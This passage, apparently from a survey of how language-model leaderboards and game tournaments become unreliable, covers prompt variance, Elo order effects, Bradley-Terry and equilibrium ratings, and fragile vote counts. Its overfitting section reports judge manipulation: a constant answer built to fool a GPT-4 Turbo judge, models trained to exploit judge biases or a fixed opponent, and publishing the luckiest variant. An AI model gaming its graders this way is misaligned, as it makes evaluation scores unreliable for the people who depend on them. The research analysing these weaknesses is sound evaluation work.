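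Other advice had little clear effect. Qwen3-32B's guides, written by the same method, changed its strength by 16 points, and general game advice lowered both models' strength by less than 20, but all three intervals included zero. A prompt seems most likely to alter a ranking when it changes the players' tactics. Giving every model the same prompt does not solve the problem, because the prompt's hints may suit one model better than another. Xie and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompts, which would treat the prompt as another source of variance.

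### Early choices in long games

Each move changes the situation that the next player faces, so one unusual choice can change the rest of the game. Xie and colleagues argue that such early deviations build up over a long game and make win rates unstable between runs. They tested GPT-4o mini on five text games, playing each game 150 times per run. Over three runs with a standard prompt, the standard deviation of its win rate averaged 44.9 per cent of the mean. This fell to 6.4 per cent when the model used prompts and notes it had improved by playing against itself.

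Most of this drop may come from measuring variation relative to the mean. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o mini won only 0.3 per cent of its games of Briscola, a card game. At such a low rate, one extra win greatly changes the relative variation. If the published numbers average the five games' relative standard deviations, luck alone would produce about 40 per cent with the standard prompt and 8 per cent with the improved one. Some other results do point to instability beyond luck. When a prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the figure was 28.7 per cent, more than twice what luck would explain, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

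Long games also give a better player more chances to pull ahead. In the tournament by He and colleagues, the standard deviation across the ten models' ratings was 26 points for single-round games, 53 for games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 for open-ended games. The open-ended games separated 37 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall ranking, while the single-round games separated only ten. These groups contain different kinds of games, so length may not be the only reason for these differences. Still, the results do not support a general rule that longer games give noisier rankings.

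### One program, many games

In CodeClash, models write programs that play for them instead of choosing each move. A program can play thousands of games with little compute, but all of those games depend on the same code. If the model wrote a poor program this time, extra games will only measure more precisely how poorly that program plays.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a related task that uses programs from CodeClash. A model watches a hidden program play, may design opponents to test it, and then tries to write a program that behaves the same way. The score is the average difference between the two programs' actions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Gemma 4 31B attempted 15 hidden programs in each of five games, and repeated the whole task five times against the same sets of opponents.

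The table gives the standard deviation of the final scores from each source. The last column shows how consistently the same hidden programs were easy or hard to copy across the five runs, where 1 is perfect consistency.

| Game | Between games within a run | Between runs | Between hidden programs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| Halite | 0.115 | 0.206 | 0.104 | 0.07 |
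| Poker | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.85 |
| RoboCode | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.41 |
| RobotRumble | 0.116 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 0.19 |

Each run's score is an average over 20 games, so the variation within a run mostly cancels out. In poker it falls from 0.089 to about 0.02, well below the differences between hidden programs. In Halite it falls to about 0.026, but the variation between runs is still 0.206. Playing unlimited games in each run would lower that figure only to about 0.204, while averaging five runs would lower it to 0.092.

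Some of the variation between runs came from outright failures. In Halite, five of the 75 attempts ended with a score of at least 0.85, and in RoboCode, 14 of 75 stopped early. An average does not distinguish a model that is usually good but sometimes fails completely from one that is always mediocre.

The reliability figures measure how well the test separates hidden programs, not how well it ranks models. Variation between runs also affects the ranking, because the other 11 models attempted each program only once. In Halite, GPT-5.4 mini's best attempts were on average 0.10 closer to the hidden programs than GPT-5's. If both models' scores vary between runs as much as Gemma's final scores did, that gap has a standard error of about 0.075, so a second run could plausibly reverse their order.

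## How match results become ratings that depend on who took part

Rating systems turn game results or judge verdicts into one number per model. Elo ratings updated match by match depend on the order of the matches. Fitting all the results at once removes that dependence, but a model's rating still depends on which opponents it met, and a couple of votes can change the order of two close models.

### Why the last match counts most in Elo

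In chess, a player's Elo rating changes after every game. If player A's rating $R_A$ gives it an expected score of $E_A$, and it actually scores $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), its new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

The expected score is the usual Elo win probability, and $K$ limits how far a single match can move a rating. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

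Suppose that models A and B both start at 1000, $K$ is 32, and each wins one of two matches.

| | A wins, then B wins | B wins, then A wins |
|---|---|---|
| After the first match | A 1016, B 984 | A 984, B 1016 |
| After the second match | A 998.5, B 1001.5 | A 1001.5, B 998.5 |

When two models each beat the other once, the first win earns 16 points and the second earns 17.5, because the second comes against a higher-rated opponent. The model that won last therefore finishes three points ahead, although the two have identical records.

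Playing more matches does not fix this. Between two evenly matched models with $K = 32$, each new match shrinks the influence of all earlier ones on the rating gap by about 9 per cent, so a result loses nine tenths of its influence after 24 more matches. The final gap has a standard deviation of about 75 points, whether the models play 200 matches or 20,000. Giving old results less weight makes sense for people, whose skill changes over time, but the skill of a fixed version of a language model stays the same.

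In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how match order affects Elo ratings, then a common way to rank language models. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled the order. When the better model won 60 per cent of matches, it reliably came out ahead. When it won 51 per cent, a single order often gave the wrong ranking, so they recommended averaging over at least 100 orders. Lowering $K$, the most a rating can change in one match, reduces the swings but makes ratings adjust more slowly. In four simulated contests among three models, a $K$ of 1 gave the wrong ranking twice, even after averaging over 100 orders, while a $K$ of 16 gave the right one each time.

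Match order still affected Elo ratings in a more recent tournament. In *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), nine models wrote jokes about 300 news headlines, and Llama 3.3 70B judged every pair of jokes about the same headline, for a total of 10,800 matches. Ajayi and Mitra computed Elo ratings from these results in ten random orders. Across those orders, the standard deviation of a model's final rating was 29.5 points on average and 37.5 at most.

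Ajayi and Mitra consider this small next to the spread of more than 200 points between models, but neighbours in the ranking are much closer, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT OSS 120B about 22 points apart. If their ratings each vary independently by 30 points, a single match order would reverse them about 30 per cent of the time. Averaging over ten orders cuts the noise to roughly nine points per model, which can still be too much. In a second tournament with 400 other prompts, the averaged Elo ratings put GPT OSS 120B eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a Bradley-Terry fit to the same matches put it 14 points behind. The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry ratings, with Elo only as a check.

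### Fitting all the results at once

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the strengths that make the whole set of results most probable. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual results, so the order of the matches cannot affect the ratings.

At the best fit, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}} = w_i,$$

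where $n_{ij}$ is the number of matches between models $i$ and $j$, $w_i$ is the number that $i$ won in total, and $\beta$ is a model's strength. If A and B have beaten each other once, only equal strengths satisfy the equation.

When every pair plays the same number of matches, the model with more wins always gets the higher rating, so Bradley-Terry ratings and average win rates put the models in the same order. *DashArena* (2026) found the same order with both methods on a benchmark where eight models built data dashboards.

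When the schedule is uneven, the fit adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. This is its main advantage over a plain win rate, but the adjustment can be wrong. To save money, Ajayi and Mitra also tried a schedule that pairs models of similar standing and uses only eight of the 36 possible pairs per prompt. Under this schedule, HumorGen-7B, a small model trained to write jokes, won 64 per cent of its matches and was rated 991. Gemini 2.5 Pro won only 34 per cent but was rated 1078, because it had faced stronger opponents. The full tournament on the same prompts reversed their order, with HumorGen at 1098 and Gemini at 1024.

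This was probably more than bad luck, because HumorGen's full-tournament rating fell 45 points outside its 95 per cent interval from the short schedule, which ran from 937 to 1053. The interval came from resampling the matches that took place, so it could not reflect how HumorGen would have done against the opponents it seldom met. The fit infers those results from the others, which is reliable only to the extent that a single strength per model explains all the results.

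### How a copied model changes the winner

That assumption fails completely when results are *non-transitive*, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No set of strengths can express this, since A would have to be both stronger and weaker than C.

Suppose that A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. If every pair plays equally often, A has the best average win rate, at 55 per cent, because it wins 70 per cent of its matches against B and 40 per cent against C. Now someone enters an exact copy of C, which has the same win rates as C against A and B and wins half its matches against C. The table gives the average win rates and the fitted Bradley-Terry ratings, on the Elo scale with the average rating set to zero.

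| Model | Win rate with three models | Rating with three models | Win rate with the copy | Rating with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | +23 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 56.7% | +35 |
| C | 45% | −23 | 46.7% | −17 |
| Copy of C | – | – | 46.7% | −17 |

B is now first, although no head-to-head win rate has changed, because A plays twice as often against the one opponent it usually loses to, and B plays twice as often against the opponent it does best against. More matches would only make both rankings more certain. The ratings are also misleading about individual pairs. With three models, they imply that A beats C 57 per cent of the time, but A wins 40 per cent of those matches.

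Copies of a model can distort predictions even when there is no cycle, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to these three models predicts that A will beat C 76 per cent of the time. With more copies of B, the matches against B dominate the fit, and the prediction rises towards 84 per cent. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between A and C grows without any new head-to-head evidence.

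Exact copies are unusual, but companies often enter several versions of one model, and these may well beat and lose to the same opponents. Entrants can also exploit the effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows that adding chosen models or prompts to an arena can substantially raise a model's Bradley-Terry rank.

Even a single unusual opponent can affect models' ratings. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports poker results from Google's platform, where each of ten models played 20,000 hands against every other. Grok 4 came third in average winnings, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It placed third because it won heavily in a few pairings, including the one with GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 per cent of matches. GPT-5 mini lost heavily overall but won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Removing GPT-5 mini would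 therefore probably have lowered Grok 4's average and might well have raised Gemini 3 Pro's.

### Whether cycles are common

Complete cycles among models seem to be rare, at least in large data sets. Ajayi and Mitra found none in either joke tournament with either judge. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found none among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers.

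Small data sets can produce cycles by chance. If three models are equally good and a coin toss decides which comes out ahead in each pair, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found about two cycles per random sample of 1,000 Werewolf games, compared with an average of 0.05 in full-size samples. An evaluator who finds a cycle in a few hundred games should therefore suspect noise first.

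Cycles are more common on individual questions. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent on 4 per cent of instructions when the models were far apart and 8 per cent when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 21 to 23 per cent, however far apart the models were. Position bias explained much of this inconsistency, but GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when swapping the answers didn't change its preference.

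These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over the whole instruction set. Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles among 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair of answers in both orders, and a few when it compared each pair in only one randomly chosen order.

### What the choice of baseline does to a ranking

Results can depend on the opponent even when they don't form a cycle. If the Bradley-Terry model described a judge's preferences perfectly, a stronger model would have a higher win rate against any baseline, so every baseline would give the same ranking. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly. Under that model, they should also have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68 per cent of its comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo won 72 per cent. Using Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would therefore rank GPT-4 Turbo higher.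 Each of these win rates has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only four models held the same position in all of them. Between any two rankings, 61 per cent of the models kept their position on average. This figure may make the rankings look less stable than they are, because a model that moves from tenth place to fifth also pushes five others down by one. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, some models of nearly equal strength would change places, because each ranking comes from a limited set of instructions. Still, the figures are a reason not to read much into a difference of one place on a leaderboard with a single baseline.

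Their remedy is a *round-robin*, in which every model plays every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. With AlpacaEval's correction for answer length already applied, the round-robin raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena for 20 models from 0.950 to 0.964. It also reduced the number of pairs ranked in a different order from Chatbot Arena's from 17 to 13 of 190. The length correction alone had reduced that number from 35 to 17. If the goal is agreement with Chatbot Arena, an evaluator who can make only one of the two improvements would therefore do better to correct for length first.

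A round-robin also takes many more comparisons, with 190 pairings for 20 models instead of the 19 that a single baseline needs. Xu and colleagues asked the judge about each pair of answers four times (twice in each order), so the full tournament on 805 instructions takes about 612,000 judgments. Their shorter alternative works like a binary search. A new model first meets one from the middle of the ranking, then opponents closer and closer to its estimated strength. Placing the twentieth model takes five pairings instead of 19, and the final rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament. HumorGen's fall under a short schedule is a reason for caution, though, because with fewer pairings a rating again depends on a few opponents.

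Copies can also change the ratings in a round-robin, because those ratings depend on the average opponent instead of one baseline. Adding the copy of C changed that average.

### Ratings that ignore copies

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a rating method *clone-invariant* if adding a copy of a model leaves all the existing ratings unchanged. Average win rates and Elo ratings are not clone-invariant. The methods that are come from game theory and do not give every opponent equal weight.

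In the simplest version, two imaginary players each choose a model to send into a match, and each wants its own model to win. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the example with the cycle, both players choose A 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent. A model's rating is its win rate against this mix. For A, counting a match against itself as even, that is

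$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 50\%.$$

B and C also score 50 per cent, so all three models tie. If someone adds a copy of C, the two versions of C split the 40 per cent, and no model's rating changes.

The prompts in an evaluation can contain duplicates too. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore add a third player, who chooses the prompt. The other two, a "king" and a "rebel", each choose a model and gain when the judge prefers its answer. The rebel gets the lowest possible score if it chooses the same model as the king. The prompt player gains when the judge clearly prefers one answer, whichever it is, so it favours prompts that separate good models. A model's rating is the change in the king's expected score if the king switched from its equilibrium strategy to always choosing that model. The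 rating is zero for the best choices and negative for the rest.

A game with three players can have many equilibria, which may give different ratings. A common rule picks the equilibrium that spreads its probabilities most evenly, but it counts each copy of an option separately. An even spread over two options gives each a probability of one half, but if someone duplicates the second option, the two identical options get two thirds between them. Liu and colleagues instead used a measure of evenness that counts options with identical results as one.

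To test the method, Liu and colleagues compared 17 models on Arena-Hard's 500 questions, then added copies of questions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking after 250 copies, but it was still first in the equilibrium rankings after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place may reflect self-preference, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A clone-invariant method protects against repeated questions and entrants, but not against a biased judge. Its guarantee is also exact only for exact copies, and the rankings shifted gradually when near-copies were added.

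### Objections to equilibrium ratings

The method needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. With 17 models, 500 prompts and eight judgments per pair on each prompt, that is 544,000 judgments. Liu and colleagues report that an ordinary computer can handle the calculation for tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts, but that going further would be difficult. Marris and colleagues simplified the calculation by using a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their choices. Their method solves a series of linear programs (a standard type of optimisation problem) and always gives a single set of ratings, which removes the need to choose among equilibria.

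An equilibrium rating is also harder to interpret. The three models in the cycle tie, so a user choosing between A and B cannot tell from their ratings that A beats B 70 per cent of the time. On Arena-Hard, one type of equilibrium put three models in joint first place and another separated them. The prompt player's weights also ignore how often a prompt is repeated. If thousands of people ask for help with the same kind of email, a clone-invariant rating discards that evidence of what people use the models for. Liu and colleagues note that ignoring repeated votes runs against the spirit of voting theory. Ignoring repetition makes sense for measuring a broad range of abilities, but not for estimating how satisfied the average user will be.

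Equilibrium ratings can also magnify sampling error. Suppose A beats C 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and A and B are almost even. If A wins 51 per cent of its matches against B, both players in the simple game always choose A, and C's rating is its win rate against A, 20 per cent. If B wins 51 per cent in a rerun, both players always choose B, and C's rating is 40 per cent. A two-point change in matches that C did not play has doubled its rating, although its average win rate is 30 per cent in both runs.

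Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced this problem when rating models at Werewolf, where win rates depend heavily on a player's role. Their rating game has three players: one chooses a role, and the other two each choose a model. The two model players each want the higher win rate in that role, while the role player wants the largest gap between the two rates. They rejected the standard Nash equilibrium because it might concentrate on the single role that best separates the models, which would make the ratings depend too much on luck in that role. Instead, they used a correlated equilibrium, which lets the players coordinate, and chose the one that spreads its weight most widely over models and roles. They also replaced each raw difference in win rate with the probability that one model is truly better, which reduces the weight of roles with noisy results.

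The new method ranked all eight models in the same order as Elo and two voting methods, probably because there were no cycles to resolve. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that it separates the leaders better. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 are two points apart in Elo, with heavily overlapping intervals, while their equilibrium ratings are −0.36 and −1.12 per cent, with intervals that overlap only slightly. Those percentages are average margins against a particular mix of opponents and roles, so unlike Elo ratings, they do not give the odds of a match between two models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not claim that the ratings are immune to copies. In tests by Liu and colleagues, choosing the most even spread in the usual way did not provide that immunity.

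### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on a very small part of the data. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. On a Chatbot Arena data set of 57,477 votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

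They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. They could not try every combination of votes, since there are 1.65 billion possible pairs alone. Refitting confirms every reversal they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes, so the numbers in the table are upper limits on the fewest removals needed.

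| Data | Who or what decided | Results removed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

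Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and model judges. They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert voters and carefully designed questions. The rating gap between its top two models may matter as much, since they also found that close ratings are easier to reverse. The basketball figure shows that this fragility isn't limited to language models.

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, one of the leading GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley-Terry fit because it compares each result with the expected one. If a leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss leaves it 0.95 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. A win would put it only 0.05 above expectation.

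Huang and colleagues test for this kind of fragility by taking a fixed set of votes and removing the ones that most affect the ranking. This fragility differs from sampling error, which comes from who happened to vote. Suppose A wins 5,100 of 10,000 comparisons with B, so the 95 per cent interval for its win rate just excludes 50 per cent. Removing 201 of A's wins, or 2 per cent of the data, puts B ahead. Removing 201 votes at random would leave A ahead by about 196 votes, give or take 14.

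The two measures also respond differently to more data. If A wins 50.1 per cent of a million comparisons, the interval again just excludes 50 per cent, so the evidence that A is better is as strong as before. But removing 0.2 per cent of the votes would now put B ahead. With enough votes, a leaderboard can therefore provide strong evidence of a tiny difference that could be reversed by removing very few of them, as a share of the total. Huang and colleagues found real cases in which a ranking based on confidence intervals had a single leader until they removed a small share of the votes.

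The lead between the two GPT-4 versions depended on two votes, so they were practically tied. In a contest between only two models with 57,477 votes, overturning a lead of two standard errors would require removing about 480 votes. The comparison is rough because Chatbot Arena has many more models. Collecting more votes might separate the two versions, or might show that they are equally good.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends the method from removing votes to other small changes in the data. Evaluators can use such checks to find the most influential votes and read them. GPT-5.1 judged both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes to be atypical of user preferences. But deleting votes because they are surprising would be a mistake, since most surprising votes are losses by highly rated models, and removing them would widen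 the leaders' advantage.

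## Whether these evaluations resist overfitting

*Overfitting* is a gain on an evaluation that does not carry over to the ability it is meant to measure. People who build model-graded tests and game tournaments often argue that these designs are hard to overfit. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. There is no fixed answer key, so a model has nothing to memorise.
2. Each run brings new questions or opponents, so preparing for the last run does not help with the next.
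3. The opponents improve along with the field, so the test never becomes too easy.
4. A better result must therefore come from a better model.

Google makes a similar argument for Kaggle Game Arena, and adds that games give a clearer signal than human votes, which are subjective.

People who argue that these evaluations resist overfitting can confuse resistance to contamination, resistance to saturation, and resistance to deliberate optimisation. A test resists deliberate optimisation if a developer can raise a model's score only by improving the ability behind it. A test can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a chess tournament has no answer sheet to leak, but a developer can still train a model on nothing but chess.

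### Public questions and new ones

The questions in MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public, so a developer can see which answers the judge prefers and train a model to write similar ones.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to train on questions like those in the test. They trained three versions of a small model, varying only how many training examples came from Chatbot Arena, the source of Arena-Hard's questions. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

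| Training examples from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise in win rate corresponds to about 200 Elo points, while accuracy on MMLU did not rise. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. The higher win rate could also reflect a real improvement in conversation, which a multiple-choice test of knowledge would mostly not measure. Open-ended questions from a source other than Chatbot Arena would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

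In its reply to the paper, Arena objects that the experiment does not show that the same training would win more human votes, because it used Arena-Hard and a model judge. This is a fair defence of Chatbot Arena, but the result applies directly to tests that use a model as judge.

New questions give better protection against leaks. In an arena where people set tasks for two computer-using agents and vote on the results, neither agent can have trained on a task written after both agents' training data closed (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026, *CoArena*). The remaining risk is that someone submits a task that closely resembles an earlier public one.

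Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations on Chatbot Arena and found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9 per cent if near-copies are included. A developer with one month's questions therefore has a small part of the next month's and a good sample of what the rest will be like. Kovuru and Jannu plan to turn agents' failed runs into training tasks for developers, so an agent may already have practised any task that comes up again.

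Some developers hold many more of these questions than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Arena replies that open models made up 40.9 per cent. The paper's total is 38.6 per cent when fully open-source models are included, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models count as open.

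Peer evaluation has a similar weakness, since models that write new questions often fall back on old ones, as they did in *Agents-as-Peers*.

### Difficulty that rises with the field

Games resist saturation in the sense that a model playing equally strong opponents wins about half the time, however good they all are, so its score stays below the maximum. Chess also leaves plenty of room to improve, since Google said in 2025 that specialised chess programs would beat every leading language model. Small games leave less room. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, so the game cannot distinguish between models that have mastered it.

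A score that stays near 50 per cent also hides progress. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play games against themselves. At three points in training, a model played the version of itself from 16 steps earlier and won 52.3, 51.7 and 50.9 per cent of the games. Those figures would be much the same whether the model had improved a lot or hardly at all.

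When a judge picks the winner, stronger competitors make the test harder only if the judge can tell which answer is better. For example, in a contest between proofs, an evaluator can replace a weak baseline with a strong one, but a judge that cannot follow either proof will not reliably pick the correct one.

### Optimising against a judge

A model can be tuned to exploit a judge that never changes. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested an extreme case, a "null model" that returns the same uninformative text for every question. The table compares its scores with the best verified results at the time.

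| Test | Constant answer | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, mark out of ten for the opening questions | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues designed the text to mislead the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Simple self-praise won less than 1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. They developed the text without using the tests' own questions, so keeping those questions secret would not have stopped them. Because the text was short, AlpacaEval's correction for length raised its win rate from 76.9 to 86.5 per cent.

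Anyone who read the answers would notice the trick, and no company could sell such a model. The experiment shows how far a judge's score can differ from the quality of the answers, but it is not evidence that real entries cheat this way. Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined developer could make the manipulation much harder to spot.

The judge in the experiment is now outdated, and Arena-Hard 2.0 uses new questions and a newer judge, so the 2024 scores don't apply to it. But changing the judge doesn't by itself fix the problem, because a new judge may have its own weaknesses. An easy check would be to enter a few competitors that each give the same answer to every question, though this can only catch known tricks.

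Ordinary training can exploit a judge even when nobody intends to cheat. If a developer rewards a model for answers that the judge scores highly, the model learns to satisfy the judge's biases as well as its standards. The best-known bias is toward longer answers. AlpacaEval corrects for it with a regression, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, 2025) proposes comparing answers only with baseline answers of similar length. Such corrections each address one known bias, and a model can still learn to exploit others during training.

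A panel of judges is harder to overfit to than a single judge, because an answer has to score well with all of them. Judges share some errors, though, so a panel gives less protection than the same number of independent judges would.

### Beating one opponent

A player can also learn to beat a particular opponent without becoming stronger in general. The best-known case comes from Go, where in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program against KataGo, which plays better than any human. It won nearly all its games by getting KataGo to blunder, yet human amateurs could easily beat the program.

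Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with language models. They trained one model only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate against that opponent rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. They interpret this as exploitation of a fixed opponent, but ordinary improvement would also raise the win rate. The better evidence is that this model gained less on reasoning tests than one trained by self-play.

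Another of their results shows that a win rate against one opponent can mean little. They trained three copies of a model, one on tic-tac-toe, one on Kuhn poker and one on a negotiation game. All three then played Pig Dice, which was new to them. The negotiation copy won 98.6 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, about as many as the other two copies did, but only 1.1 per cent of its games against those two.

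A large opponent pool limits what a developer can gain from such tricks. Suppose ten models are equally good and each plays the other nine equally often. One model then learns a trick that raises its win rate against a single opponent from 50 to 90 per cent. A Bradley-Terry fit would rate it about 28 points above the average. If that opponent were the only baseline, the same trick would raise its rating by 382 points. A large pool gives less protection if the trick works on several opponents, and the trick used against KataGo also beat other Go programs.

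### What training on games teaches

Developers can train on any game that a leaderboard announces. This could do harm because skill at one game seems to transfer only partly to other tasks, judging by Liu and colleagues' single-game models. The table gives these models' win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Version of the model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
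| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% |
| Trained on negotiation | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| Trained on all three | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |

Each single-game model gained 24 to 39 points on its own game. On the other two games, the changes ranged from a 5-point loss to a 15-point gain. A leaderboard for tic-tac-toe alone would have shown a large improvement in a model whose poker had hardly changed. Some of the gains probably came from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves, because the instruction-tuned version did about as well overall.

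Training on all three games improved other kinds of reasoning, but mostly in base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The average score on eight tests, mainly of maths, rose by 8.0 to 10.5 points for three base models, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points for two models that had already been trained further. The models on public leaderboards are more like those two, although far larger.

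In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach with many more games. They had a language model write 26 new ones and checked each by having a second model program it independently from the same rules. Small models first learned by imitating a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and then played against themselves. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation raised the average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9.

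Most of that gain came from imitating the larger model's reasoning, which did not have to come from games. Imitating its solutions to ordinary reasoning problems gave a score of 60.8. When Li and colleagues removed the written reasoning and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8, far below its starting point, probably because the model had learned to answer without reasoning first. Across four models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points. On one of them, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary reasoning problems worked clearly better than games (53.7 against 47.9).

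Using more varied games raised the average from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, with the amount of play held constant. *Stratagem* (2026) describes ordinary self-play as learning rules of thumb that suit one game, which may explain why a few games do less. Evaluators therefore have reason to use many games and add new ones, as Google plans to do, because a developer who has to prepare for dozens of unfamiliar games has less to gain from narrow training.

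### Publishing the luckiest variant

Noise gives developers a way to raise a score without changing the model at all. Suppose a company tests $N$ equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will exceed the true one by

$$\text{gain} = c_N \times \text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of one variant's score and $c_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. The table converts this into Elo points for an arena where people vote, assuming evenly matched contests without ties.

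| Equal variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 25 | 1.97 | 22 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These gains are small compared with the full range of a leaderboard, but most are larger than the seven-point gap between the top two text models on Arena in late November 2026.

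Singh and colleagues found that companies were privately testing many model variants on Chatbot Arena. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 unreleased models that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Arena replies that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

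To test the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical entries with intervals this wide should differ by about 12 points on average. But it does not answer the complaint, because a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes only its best score.

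The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in one part of their paper and about 100 points from ten in another. Arena objects in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. In Arena's simulation, based on its real data, the best of 50 identical variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This fits the 14 points in the table, since ties reduce the noise.

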